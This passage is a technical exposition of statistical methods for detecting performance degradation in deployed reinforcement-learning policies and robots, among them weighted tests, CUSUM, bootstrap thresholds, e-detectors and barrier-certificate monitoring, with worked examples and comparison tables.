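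In the example, suppose $\varepsilon=3$, which means a drop of 0.3 per step over 100 episodes. The plain average has $6/\sqrt{101}\approx0.60$ inside the brackets and a power of about 15%. The weighted test has $3\sqrt{1.01}\approx3.01$ and a power of about 91%. Ignoring the noisy step would also give a power of about 91%, so including it in a plain average greatly reduces the power.

The weighted term is always at least as large as the plain one. The square of their ratio is the gain

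$$G^2=\frac{1}{T^2}\,\Bigl(\sum_{i,j}(\Sigma_0)_{ij}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i,j}(\Sigma_0^{-1})_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Multiplying the covariance matrix and its inverse by $\mathbf 1$ on both sides adds up all the entries of each. For the two steps, $G^2=101\times1.01/4\approx25.5$. The evidence for a fixed drop grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the plain average needs about 25.5 times as many episodes to reach the same power, or roughly 2,550 episodes to match the weighted test with 100. In the simulated Pendulum task, Greenberg and Mannor found variances that differed between steps by up to five orders of magnitude. Two independent steps with variances that far apart would have a $G^2$ of about 25,000.

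The gain can also be 1, which means no advantage. Greenberg and Mannor write it as

$$G^2=1+\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)^2$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_0$, the variances along its independent directions of variation. They state that all the $w_{ij}$ are positive, so that any difference between eigenvalues would produce a gain. This is not quite right, because some $w_{ij}$ can be zero. Two steps with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 have different eigenvalues, but their weights are equal and $G^2=1$. The weighted test helps only when the rows of the covariance matrix have different sums.

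Greenberg says the test beats the simple mean even without normality, but the proof assumes an equal drop at every step.

### When the weights hide a loss

Suppose a fault raises the quiet step's mean reward by 0.1 and lowers the noisy step's by 5. The expected return falls by 4.9, but the weighted statistic changes by

$$1\times0.1+0.01\times(-5)=+0.05$$

The weighted test's statistic rises under this fault, so the test is less likely to raise an alarm than in healthy operation, and more data make an alarm even less likely. Over 100 episodes with normally distributed rewards, the plain average would detect the fault more than 99.9% of the time. The weighted test, set for a 5% false-alarm probability, would raise an alarm only 1.6% of the time.

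Similarly, when Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pole in Pendulum, some rewards fell, but the ones with large weights rose slightly. They write that the uniform test is "doomed to falter" in such cases.

No single set of weights is best for every fault. *Applications of the Wei-Lachin Multivariate One-Sided Test for Multiple Outcomes* (Lachin, 2014) considers a similar problem in medicine, where researchers test whether a treatment improves several outcomes at once. The best weights depend on the pattern of improvements. In the notation used here, if rewards at the different steps fall in the proportions $\delta$, the best weights are $\Sigma_0^{-1}\delta$.

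Since nobody knows the pattern beforehand, it makes sense to choose weights that are never very bad. Lachin reports a proof by Frick that, when outcomes are positively correlated, a simple sum has the smallest worst-case loss of power relative to the best weights. When the variances differ substantially, Lachin suggests dividing each outcome by its standard deviation before adding. For the two-step task, this gives weights of 1 and 0.1.

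The next table compares the three sets of weights on the two-step task. Each figure is the number of episodes a test needs, divided by the number needed with the best weights for that fault.

| Steps that lose reward | Plain sum (1, 1) | Standardised sum (1, 0.1) | Weighted test (1, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet step only | 101 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Both equally | 25.5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Noisy step only | 1.01 | 2 | 101 |

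The weighted test detects a loss confined to the noisy step as poorly as the plain sum detects one confined to the quiet step. The standardised sum is never the best of the three when only one step is affected, but it never needs more than twice the minimum. An engineer who doesn't know which faults to expect might reasonably prefer it. None of these sums is reliable when some rewards rise while others fall, although the standardised sum would still fall by 0.4 in the failure case above.

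#### Negative weights

Correlation between the two steps can cause a worse problem by making one weight negative. If the correlation is 0.5, the weights become about 1.27 and −0.05, and a fault that lowers only the noisy reward then raises the statistic.

The weight on the noisy reward is negative because the two rewards share some noise. When the noisy reward is unusually low by chance, the quiet one is probably a little low too, so subtracting a small part of the noisy reward removes some of this shared noise. If both steps lose the same amount, which is the fault the method was designed for, it works well and $G^2$ rises to about 33.7. It can fail badly on other faults.

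According to Lista, one of two measurements gets a negative weight when their correlation exceeds $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. In the example, this limit is only 0.1. *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (2013) extends the analysis to any number of measurements and finds that negative weights always indicate high correlation, in the sense that raising one or more correlations further would make the combined estimate more precise.

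Lista warns that the estimate's precision depends strongly on the correlation in this range, so the correlation must be known accurately. With 100 reference episodes, the standard error of a small correlation is about 0.1, so engineers could not reliably tell from the data whether the noisy step's weight should be positive or negative. They can at least check for negative weights before deployment, since the weights depend only on the reference data.

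Medical statisticians know this problem from O'Brien's generalised least squares test, whose weights are also the row sums of an inverse matrix, but of correlations instead of covariances. Yousefi, Gewily and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency of multivariate tests in trials in progressive supranuclear palsy*, note that these weights can be negative. The test may then no longer test for change in only one direction, and it can falsely indicate a benefit when a treatment worsens some symptoms and improves none.

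### Looking for a loss in only part of the episode

Greenberg and Mannor's *partial degradation test* is for faults that affect only some steps. It assumes that a fraction $p$ of the steps lose $\varepsilon$ each and the rest stay the same, but doesn't specify which steps are affected. An exact likelihood ratio would require searching every possible set of affected steps. With 40 blocks per episode and $p=0.9$, there are 91,390 possible sets of 36 blocks.

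For small drops, a much quicker calculation gives nearly the same statistic:

1. Subtract the healthy means from the rewards and multiply the result by $\Sigma^{-1}$.
2. Add up the transformed values for each step of the episode across all recent episodes.
3. Sort these totals and add the lowest $pT$ of them.

With $p=0.9$, the value Greenberg and Mannor used, the test drops the 10% of steps with the highest totals. Gains at a few steps with large weights then no longer cancel losses at other steps.

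Greenberg and Mannor prove that, for normal rewards, the power of this test is within $\mathcal O(\varepsilon)$ of the maximum, so the shortfall shrinks at least in proportion to the drop. This guarantee is weak, because a monitor that ignored the data and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would also satisfy it. As the drop shrinks, the power of any test approaches its false-alarm probability, and for normal rewards that gap also shrinks at least in proportion to the drop.

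The proof also applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to the highest likelihood ratio over all possible sets of steps, but the lemma guarantees the best test only for one known set. Different sets have different best weights, so no single test can have the most power for all of them. Support for the partial test therefore comes from the reasoning behind it and from simulations.

The partial test helps only a little with the two-step failure. With $p=0.5$, it keeps the lower of the two transformed totals. The quiet step's total varies ten times as much as the noisy step's, so it largely determines the threshold. The loss in the noisy step therefore has to build up for a long time before it crosses that threshold. The test needs about 1,100 episodes to have an even chance of detecting the fault, while the plain average needs about 11. Greenberg and Mannor likewise found that the partial test could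 not overcome the extreme differences between weights in Pendulum.

### Running several tests together

Different tests miss different faults, so Greenberg and Mannor also propose a *mixed degradation test*. In their main description, it runs the plain average, the partial test and Hotelling's test in parallel, while an appendix describes a version with only the first two. The appendix version calculates each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least as low in healthy operation, and takes the smaller one. The monitor has to calibrate its alarm threshold for this minimum rather than for a single test, because running two tests makes a false alarm more likely.

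Hotelling's test looks for a change in the means in any direction, including improvements, which makes it less sensitive to a simple drop. It would need about 49 episodes to detect the two-step failure with 90% power, compared with 36 for the plain average. Lachin calculates that, for two outcomes with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, a simple sum is 32% more efficient than a test of Hotelling's type. The disadvantage grows with the number of steps. By a similar calculation, Hotelling's test on 40 blocks would need about four times as many episodes as the uniform test to detect an equal drop with 90% power. *A prediction‐based test for multiple endpoints* also reports that O'Brien's tests outperform Hotelling's when all the effects have the same direction and a similar size.

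Running tests in parallel reduces each test's power, because each one needs a stricter threshold. In the two-step task, the monitor can run the plain average and the weighted test with a 2.5% false-alarm probability each, which keeps the total at or below 5%. For the equal drop with $\varepsilon=3$, the weighted test's power then falls from 91% to 85%. This small loss is worth accepting because, over 100 episodes, the plain average has a more than 99% chance of detecting the fault that the weighted test missed.

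No theorem shows that the mixed test is optimal, but the medical evidence supports the idea behind it. Yousefi and colleagues simulated trials for a rare brain disease that doctors assess with many scores. A sum of the scores had moderate to high power when a treatment affected all of them consistently. Methods that tested each score separately did better when the treatment affected only a few. They concluded that no single procedure suits every pattern of effects.

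### Later theory for repeating signals

Greenberg and Mannor's theorems concern the power of one test on a fixed amount of data. Methods from *quickest change detection*, a branch of statistics, minimise the detection delay for a given limit on false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Statistically Periodic Processes with Unknown Post-Change Distribution* (Oleyaeimotlagh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) studies signals whose distribution repeats every $T$ steps, such as city traffic counts and heartbeats. Episodes of fixed length fit this description, but the theory also assumes that all steps are independent.

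When the distribution after the change is known, a periodic version of CUSUM updates its score $C_n$ at every step:

$$C_{n+1}=\max(C_n,0)+\log\frac{g_{n+1}(X_{n+1})}{f_{n+1}(X_{n+1})}$$

Here $f$ is the healthy distribution for that step of the cycle and $g$ is the distribution after the change. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. If the rewards are normal and every mean drops by $\varepsilon$, each logarithm is $\varepsilon/\sigma_i^2$ times the reward's shortfall, plus a constant. These weights are proportional to those in the uniform degradation test for independent steps.

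If $\beta$ is the average number of steps before a false alarm, the worst-case delay is approximately $\log\beta/I$ for large $\beta$, and no other method does better in this limit. The quantity $I$ is the average information per step about the change. For a uniform drop it equals

$$I=\frac{\varepsilon^2\,\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}\mathbf 1}{2T}$$

The term $\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}\mathbf 1$, which determines the power of the weighted test, therefore also determines how quickly this method can detect a drop. In the two-step task, with a drop of 0.3 per step and one false alarm per 10,000 steps on average, the formula gives a delay of about 400 steps, or 200 episodes.

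Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues also consider changes after which the distribution is unknown. They assume that the possible distributions include a *least favourable* one, which in a precise sense gives the weakest evidence of a change. A monitor designed for that distribution has the shortest possible worst-case average delay, provided that a change that hasn't yet begun is equally likely to begin at each step. For independent normal rewards that each lose at least $\varepsilon_0$, the least favourable case is a loss of exactly $\varepsilon_0$ at every step. The drops therefore needn't be equal, and some may be much larger than others, but the result still excludes the two-step failure, in which one reward rises.

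Their method for changes that affect an unknown set of steps has a stronger guarantee than the partial degradation test. They calculate a likelihood-ratio statistic for each possible set and take a weighted average, whereas the partial test keeps only the most suspicious set. As the permitted false-alarm probability approaches zero, the average detection delay approaches the theoretical minimum for whichever set has changed. In the two-step task, one of these statistics would use only the noisy step's rewards, so a small improvement in the quiet step could not cancel it. However, the designer has to specify how the rewards would look after a change, and the number of possible sets grows quickly with episode length.

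A worn knee gets worse over time, so the reward distribution keeps changing after the initial change. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues, 2023) extends the least-favourable approach to this situation and proves that it gives an exactly optimal worst-case method if a suitable least favourable distribution exists. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) adds uncertainty about the distribution before the change. This is more realistic, because an operator knows the healthy robot's rewards only from a limited number of recorded trips.

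## Proofs about false alarms when a monitor checks continuously

A test's 5% false-alarm probability applies to a single run, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the monitor repeats the test. In Greenberg and Mannor's HalfCheetah experiments, the monitor checked the rewards 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, each time with lookback horizons of 5 and 50 episodes, for a total of 4,000 tests. If each test had a 5% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when nothing had changed, the monitor would make 200 false rejections on average for a healthy robot.

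The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests, so each test may reject only 0.00125% of the time. This keeps the total false-alarm probability at or below 5% however the tests depend on each other, but it loses power when they share data. With 40 blocks of rewards per episode, two consecutive windows of 50 episodes share 1,999 of their 2,000 blocks and nearly always give the same answer. The total false-alarm probability is then far below 5%, and the monitor misses degradation that it could have caught.

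### CUSUM and its independence assumption

CUSUM avoids separate windows by keeping one running score. Let $z_n$ be the shortfall of reward $n$ below its healthy mean, measured in standard deviations. The score is

$$S_n=\max(0,\;S_{n-1}+z_n-k)$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit. The allowance $k$ makes the score drift downwards while the robot is healthy. The maximum stops a long good spell from building up credit that would hide a later decline. The designer has to choose in advance which size of drop to look for, because the best $k$ is half that drop. Greenberg and Mannor used 0.5, which suits a drop of one standard deviation.

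If rewards are independent and normal, a CUSUM limit of 5 gives a false alarm about every 930 steps on average and detects a drop of one standard deviation in about 10 steps. If each reward instead keeps its value for four steps before a new one is drawn at random, a single unlucky value counts four times, and false alarms come about every 60 steps. Correlations in HalfCheetah last much longer than four steps, so the textbook limits are useless there. Greenberg and Mannor therefore set CUSUM's limit by simulation, using the same method as for their own tests.

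### Resampling whole episodes

They call this method BFAR, for bootstrap for false-alarm-rate control. A *bootstrap* draws new samples at random from recorded data. With the HalfCheetah settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 whole episodes from the reference data, with replacement, and join them into one record. The first 50 fill the longest lookback window, and the other 50 represent the period of use.
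2. Run all 4,000 tests on this record, just as the monitor would after deployment.
3. Keep only the smallest p-value.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times.
5. Set the alarm threshold at the value that 5% of these smallest p-values fall below.

The smallest p-value in a run determines whether the run contains an alarm, so 5% of the simulated healthy runs contain one. Keeping each episode whole preserves the correlations within it. The simulation also accounts for the overlap between windows, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. BFAR works with any statistic, including the weighted sum of rewards, and with several at once.

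Setting the alarm threshold requires enough random samples to measure very small p-values. Greenberg and Mannor calculate each p-value by drawing $B$ further samples from the reference data and counting how many have a statistic at least as low as the observed one. The p-value is $(1+\text{count})/(1+B)$, so it can't be lower than 0.001 if $B$ is 999. A healthy robot reaches this minimum in about one test per thousand, or four times in an average run. If more than 5% of the simulated runs reach it, the threshold equals the minimum, and the monitor can never raise an alarm because no p-value can fall below the threshold. Greenberg and Mannor's program checks for this and warns the user. The whole calculation took about half an hour per environment and statistic on one processor core, and an operator needs to do it only once, before deployment.

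In tests on new healthy episodes, false-alarm rates were close to the intended 5%. Each rate came from 100 runs, so its sampling error is about four percentage points either way. No theorem guarantees BFAR's false-alarm rate for a finite amount of reference data, so these measurements are the main evidence that BFAR works.

The method assumes that episodes are independent and come from the same process as the reference data. Its simulation draws episodes at random, so it can't account for correlation between neighbouring ones. If the returns of any two trips in a 50-trip window have a correlation of just 0.02, perhaps because they share the same weather, the standard deviation of the window's average rises by 41%. A check on that average that should reject once in 1,000 times then rejects about 14 times in 1,000. Real data streams often contain much stronger dependence.

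BFAR also controls false alarms only within the chosen period. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% per 50 episodes, the chance of at least one over 1,000 episodes, or five days of work for the parcel robot, is about 64% if the 20 blocks are independent, since $1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$. An operator can simulate a longer period instead, but this makes the threshold stricter and reduces power.

### Evidence as a bet against the null hypothesis

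Another family of methods needs no simulation and allows any number of checks. Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, explain these methods through a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis. Before each observation, the gambler stakes all their wealth on a bet whose expected payout is no more than the stake if the null is true. The gambler is therefore unlikely to get rich if the null is true, so growing rich is evidence against it.

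This wealth is an example of an *e-process*: a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value under the null is at most 1, whatever rule determines when to stop. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often an e-process $M_n$ can grow large by chance:

$$P\left(\sup_{n} M_n\ge\frac1\alpha\right)\le\alpha$$

With $\alpha=5\%$, the threshold is 20. If the gambler quits on reaching 20 units and had more than a 5% chance of getting there, the gambler would leave with more than one unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The supremum covers all future steps, so a monitor can check after every step for years and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

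For the parcel robot, rescale the return of each trip to a number $X_n$ between 0 and 1. The null hypothesis is that, whatever has happened so far, the next return averages at least 0.8. The evidence starts at 1, and each episode multiplies it:

$$M_n=M_{n-1}\,\bigl(1+(0.8-X_n)\bigr)$$

This is an e-process because the second factor is never below 0.8 and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis. If every return falls to 0.6, each episode multiplies the evidence by 1.2. The evidence reaches 18.5 after 16 episodes and 22.2 after 17, when the monitor raises an alarm.

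The returns needn't be independent, normal or identically distributed, which is a large advantage over BFAR. But the null refers to the average *given the past*. Suppose a healthy robot averages 0.85 overall but only 0.75 in the afternoons, when its battery is low. The null is false every afternoon, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the probability of a false alarm. The operator would have to set the baseline at a level that the healthy robot maintains even in its worst periods.

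#### How much to stake

A more general bet multiplies the evidence by $1+\lambda(0.8-X_n)$, where the stake $\lambda$ can be anything from 0 to 5. If every return is exactly 0.6, a stake of 5 doubles the evidence each time and raises an alarm after five episodes. But real returns vary. Suppose $X_n$ is 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 if it doesn't, and on-time arrivals fall from 80% to 60%. With a stake of 5, a single on-time arrival then reduces the evidence to zero permanently. The stake with the fastest long-run growth is 1.25, which takes roughly 29 trips to reach the threshold. A stake of 1 is almost as good, at about 30.

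Clerico and colleagues argue that long-run growth is often the wrong aim, because a late alarm may be useless. Suppose that in the on-time example an alarm is useful only within the first three trips. With a stake of 1.25, even three late parcels in a row raise the evidence only to 8, so the monitor can't raise an alarm in time. With a stake of 5, it raises an alarm if the first two parcels are late, which happens 16% of the time after the decline and 4% of the time before it. Clerico and colleagues assign a value to each possible alarm time and look for the betting strategy with the highest expected value. They prove that this strategy depends only on the time and the current wealth, not the full history. Their theory assumes independent observations and a specified alternative, so it suits a known fault better than an unknown one.

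### Restarting the evidence

A single e-process takes longer to detect degradation the longer the robot has been healthy, which is a serious weakness in long deployments. If the healthy robot earns 0.9 per trip, each trip multiplies the evidence by 0.9, so after 100 trips it has shrunk to about 0.00003. If returns then fall to 0.6, the monitor needs 75 trips to raise an alarm, compared with 17 if they had fallen at the start. After 1,000 healthy trips, it needs 595.

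Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every observation. In gambling terms, a new gambler with one unit joins before each trip, and the monitor tracks their combined wealth. For the parcel robot this total is easy to update:

$$M_n=(M_{n-1}+1)\,\bigl(1+(0.8-X_n)\bigr)$$

After $n$ trips the gamblers have brought in $n$ units, so under the null their total $M_n$ has an expected value of at most $n$. The same bound holds at any stopping time $\tau$, so $\mathbb E[M_\tau]\le\mathbb E[\tau]$. A process with this property is called an *e-detector*. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches $A$, the average number of trips before a false alarm is at least $A$, because $A\le\mathbb E[M_\tau]\le\mathbb E[\tau]$ when $\tau$ is the time of the alarm.

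This guarantee is weaker than Ville's. A false alarm will eventually occur, and a threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 trips before it. The average can also be high even when many false alarms come early. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) therefore also bounds the probability of a false alarm within the first $m$ observations by $m/A$. With a threshold of 1,000, this bound is 5% for the first 50 trips, the same target as in Greenberg and Mannor's experiments but without their assumption that episodes are independent.

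Shin and colleagues also describe two variants. One keeps only the richest gambler's wealth, as CUSUM does. The other gives later gamblers less starting money. Gambler $s$ receives $1/(s(s+1))$ units, so all the gamblers together never bring in more than one unit. This restores the 5% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table compares the methods for a robot whose returns fall from exactly 0.9 to exactly 0.6.

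| Method | Threshold | False-alarm guarantee | Delay after 100 healthy trips | Delay after 1,000 healthy trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single e-process | 20 | At most 5%, ever | 75 | 595 |
| Restarts with shrinking starting money | 20 | At most 5%, ever | 52 | 78 |
| Restarts, richest gambler only | 1,000 | At least 1,000 trips on average | 38 | 38 |
| Restarts, combined wealth | 1,000 | At least 1,000 trips on average | 24 | 24 |

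For a robot that works for years, the last row is the most practical choice in the table. Shin and colleagues recommend tracking the gamblers' combined wealth rather than the richest gambler's wealth because, at the same threshold, it never raises the alarm later. An engineer with good reference data could use simulation to find a lower threshold for the richest-gambler version, which would narrow the difference in alarm times.

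One test of an e-detector used the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. The null hypothesis was that the average difference was −1 or lower, and the test looked for an improvement to more than +1. It used no simulator or stable reference period, and assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000, which guarantees an average of more than ten regular seasons before a false alarm, the e-detector found a change during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team in 2014. The same method would detect a decline if the signs were reversed.

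According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors are the first methods with proven bounds on the average time to a false alarm for many problems in which the distributions are unknown. These bounds hold for the worst distribution allowed by the null hypothesis, so the monitor is usually more conservative than necessary on typical data.

### Ignoring harmless shifts

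BFAR's null hypothesis is that nothing has changed. An operator may prefer to tolerate small losses, and Greenberg and Mannor leave this extension to future research. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, build the tolerance into the null. They study models that make predictions, such as classifiers, and measure performance by the *risk*, the expected loss per prediction. For a robot, the loss could be one minus the rescaled return. The null is

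$$R_{\text{use}}\le R_{\text{ref}}+\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the risk on the reference data, $R_{\text{use}}$ is the risk after deployment, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the operator will accept. New rubber on the parcel robot's feet changes the data, but if the robot walks as well as before, the null remains true.

Neither risk is known exactly, so the monitor calculates an upper confidence bound for $R_{\text{ref}}$ once and updates a lower confidence bound for $R_{\text{use}}$ after each observation. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus $\varepsilon$. The lower bounds form a *confidence sequence*, meaning that with high probability they are all correct at the same time. If the upper bound and the sequence of lower bounds each have a 2.5% chance of error, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

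This calculation includes the uncertainty in the reference data, which a fixed baseline such as 0.8 leaves out. On a scale from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, gives a margin of 0.078 for 300 reference episodes and 0.014 for 10,000. With 300, a monitor may therefore never detect a drop of 0.05, even if its tolerance is set to zero. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend newer bounds that are tighter when losses vary little.

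The proofs require that the loss have known limits and that somebody supply at least some correct answers, although these may arrive late. A robot with a measured reward meets the second requirement automatically.

When conditions drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas's null hypothesis concerns the average risk since deployment, which can delay the alarm. Suppose the parcel robot works well for 1,000 trips and its loss then rises by 0.2, with a tolerance of 0.05. The average doesn't exceed the tolerance until 334 trips later, so the null is still true until then. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same kind of running average. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each observation and raising an alarm when any of them rejects, which again controls the average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection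 via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to the same problem, and its expected delay is shorter when the harm is larger.

### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, used an e-process to monitor safety within a single episode. A *barrier certificate* is a function $B$ that gives each state a danger score. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 outside a chosen safe region. Inside the region, the expected next score must not exceed the current one:

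$$\mathbb E\bigl[B(x_{t+1})\mid x_0,\dots,x_t\bigr]\le B(x_t)$$

If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the starting score $B(x_0)$. But engineers often train $B$ as a neural network, so the last condition may fail in states the training data didn't cover, or after the dynamics change. The monitor uses this condition as its null hypothesis. It needs the state at every step, but no rewards or model of the dynamics.

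#### The betting rule

Let $\delta_{t+1}=B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t)$ be the change in the score. Each step multiplies the evidence by $1+\lambda_t\delta_{t+1}$, so a rising score counts against the certificate. The stake depends on recent changes:

$$\lambda_t=\min\left\{\max\left(\frac{S_t}{Q_t},\,0\right),\;U,\;\frac{1}{B(x_t)}\right\}$$

Here $S_t=\gamma S_{t-1}+\delta_t$ and $Q_t=\gamma Q_{t-1}+\delta_t^2$ are discounted sums of the past changes and their squares. Cao and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.92 and the cap $U$ to 100, and add a tiny constant to $Q_t$ to avoid dividing by zero. The limit $1/B(x_t)$ keeps the evidence from going negative, because the score can fall by at most its current value.

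When the danger score has been falling, $S_t$ is negative and the stake is zero, so the evidence doesn't shrink during safe periods, whereas it did for the parcel robot. Without discounting, $S_t$ would equal $B(x_t)-B(x_0)$, and an early fall in the score could hide a later rise.

The simplest alternative always stakes $1/B(x_t)$. The evidence then equals $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$, the ratio of the current score to the starting score. This direct method has the same false-alarm guarantee, but it reacts slowly when the starting score is high.

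#### An alarm threshold that changes over time

Episodes have a time limit of $K$ steps, and Cao and colleagues let the threshold vary over that period:

$$M_t\ge\frac{a^{K-t}}{\alpha}$$

With $a=1$, this is Ville's constant threshold. A larger $a$ requires more evidence early in the episode, which prevents some alarms caused by brief disturbances and keeps the false-alarm probability at or below $\alpha$. A smaller $a$ gives earlier alarms but raises the bound on that probability to $\alpha a^{1-K}$. There is a proof that no threshold that dips below $1/\alpha$ can keep the bound at $\alpha$ for every e-process.

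The evidence returns to 1 at the start of each episode, so the guarantee applies to each episode separately. With a 5% false-alarm limit per episode, a parcel robot making 200 trips a day could average up to ten false alarms daily. A Bonferroni correction would limit the chance of any false alarm that day to 5%, but it would raise the threshold from 20 to 4,000. The reset also discards evidence, so a slightly worn knee that raises the evidence only to 3 on each trip would never trigger an alarm.

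#### Tests on simulated systems

Cao and colleagues first tested a one-dimensional system and a two-dimensional oscillator, both with certificates they had proved valid. They then disturbed the oscillator from step 100 onwards, which made its certificate invalid, and added a second oscillator with a neural-network certificate that was invalid from the start. For each system they ran 1,000 episodes of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with $\alpha$ at 5%. The table gives results for the constant threshold. "Flagged" is the percentage of starting states from which more than 5% of episodes had an alarm, and "highest" is the alarm rate for the starting state with the most alarms.

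| System | Certificate | Flagged, adaptive stake | Flagged, direct method | Highest, adaptive stake | Highest, direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | Valid | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| Oscillator | Valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Disturbed oscillator | Invalid | 82.1% | 18.1% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Second oscillator | Invalid | 79.0% | 24.0% | 96.3% | 69.4% |

Both methods kept their guarantee, and the adaptive stake detected invalid certificates from far more starting states. But an invalid certificate doesn't always mean danger. The disturbed oscillator never left its safe region, even though a threshold that was stricter early on triggered an alarm in 47% of its episodes. On the second oscillator, 42.9% of episodes became unsafe, and stopping at the alarm under the same threshold reduced this to 22.7%.

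#### A robot policy with a protective stop

The last experiment used $\pi_{0.5}$, a pre-trained vision-language-action model, to control a simulated robot arm. The tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers introduced six faults, which rotated the arm's movement commands, suppressed small commands or pushed the hand with a constant force. An alarm stopped the arm by setting the motion command to zero and locking the joints. There were 180 faulty runs, each lasting up to 300 steps, or 15 seconds. Without this stop, the arm left its safe region in 46.1% of them and completed the task in 6.7%.

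The next table shows the results with the stop at three threshold settings and $\alpha$ = 10%. The guarantee is the upper limit on false alarms per episode if the certificate is valid.

| Threshold early in the episode | False-alarm guarantee | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 27% | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Constant | 10% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Higher | 10% | 36.1% | 6.7% |

Cao and colleagues' main result, the lowest rate of unsafe runs, therefore comes with a much weaker guarantee than a 10% limit on false alarms. None of the 30 runs without a fault had an alarm at any setting, but 30 runs are too few to exclude a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. The guarantee also assumes a valid certificate, and nobody proved that the robot's certificate was valid. The researchers trained one neural network per task on 20 fault-free runs, successful or not, and 120 constructed unsafe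 states. If the network's score tends to rise in normal operation, an alarm is statistically correct but a nuisance to the operator.

The network reads 134 coordinates of the simulator's state, including the exact positions of objects. A physical robot would have to estimate many of these from its cameras, and the experiment didn't test how errors in the estimates affect the alarms. The calculation takes only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

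The stop prevented unsafe movements but didn't help the robot complete the task. With a linear correction to the robot's movement commands, fitted using three additional runs, 56.1% of the faulty runs completed the task and only one of the 180 became unsafe.

Some faults could move the arm out of the safe region before the evidence reached the monitor's threshold. This happened within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, when a force of 25 newtons pushed the arm during the drawer task, or when a fault rotated its commands by 137 or 180 degrees during the bowl task.

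## Proofs about changes a passive monitor misses or catches too late

A *passive* monitor reads data from the policy's ordinary work and never alters the robot's actions. All the monitors described so far are passive. Better statistics can shorten their detection delay only up to a point, and some changes don't affect the data they read.

### The shortest possible delay

Gary Lorden proved this limit in 1971, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, count the theory behind it among his fundamental contributions. Lorden considered the worst case, in which the timing of the change and the data before it make detection slowest. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the result for independent observations. If false alarms are rare, with $\beta$ episodes between them on average, the smallest worst-case delay any monitor can achieve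 is about $\log\beta/D$. Here $D$, the information per episode, is the average log-likelihood ratio after the change. It is larger when the healthy and degraded distributions overlap less. The formula is the same as for the periodic version of CUSUM, with episodes instead of steps.

For a normal signal with standard deviation $\sigma$ whose mean falls by $d$, the information $D$ is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the parcel robot's return falls by half a standard deviation, $D$ is 0.125. With one false alarm per 1,000 episodes, $\log\beta$ is about 6.9, so the formula gives a delay of about 55 episodes.

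The formula holds in the limit as the false-alarm rate approaches zero, and it overestimates the minimum delay at practical rates. CUSUM achieves the exact minimum of Lorden's worst-case delay when observations are independent and both distributions are known. The last column of the table uses a standard approximation for CUSUM's delay.

| Drop in standard deviations | Episodes between false alarms | Delay from the formula | Approximate true minimum |
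|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 55 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 221 | 83 |

For the half-deviation drop, the formula overshoots by about 24 episodes at both false-alarm rates. But it accurately predicts the effect of making false alarms ten times rarer, which adds about 18 episodes in both columns.

The limit doesn't depend on Lorden's pessimistic worst-case measure. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), Lai later derived a similar bound for a milder measure, which averages over the data before the change.

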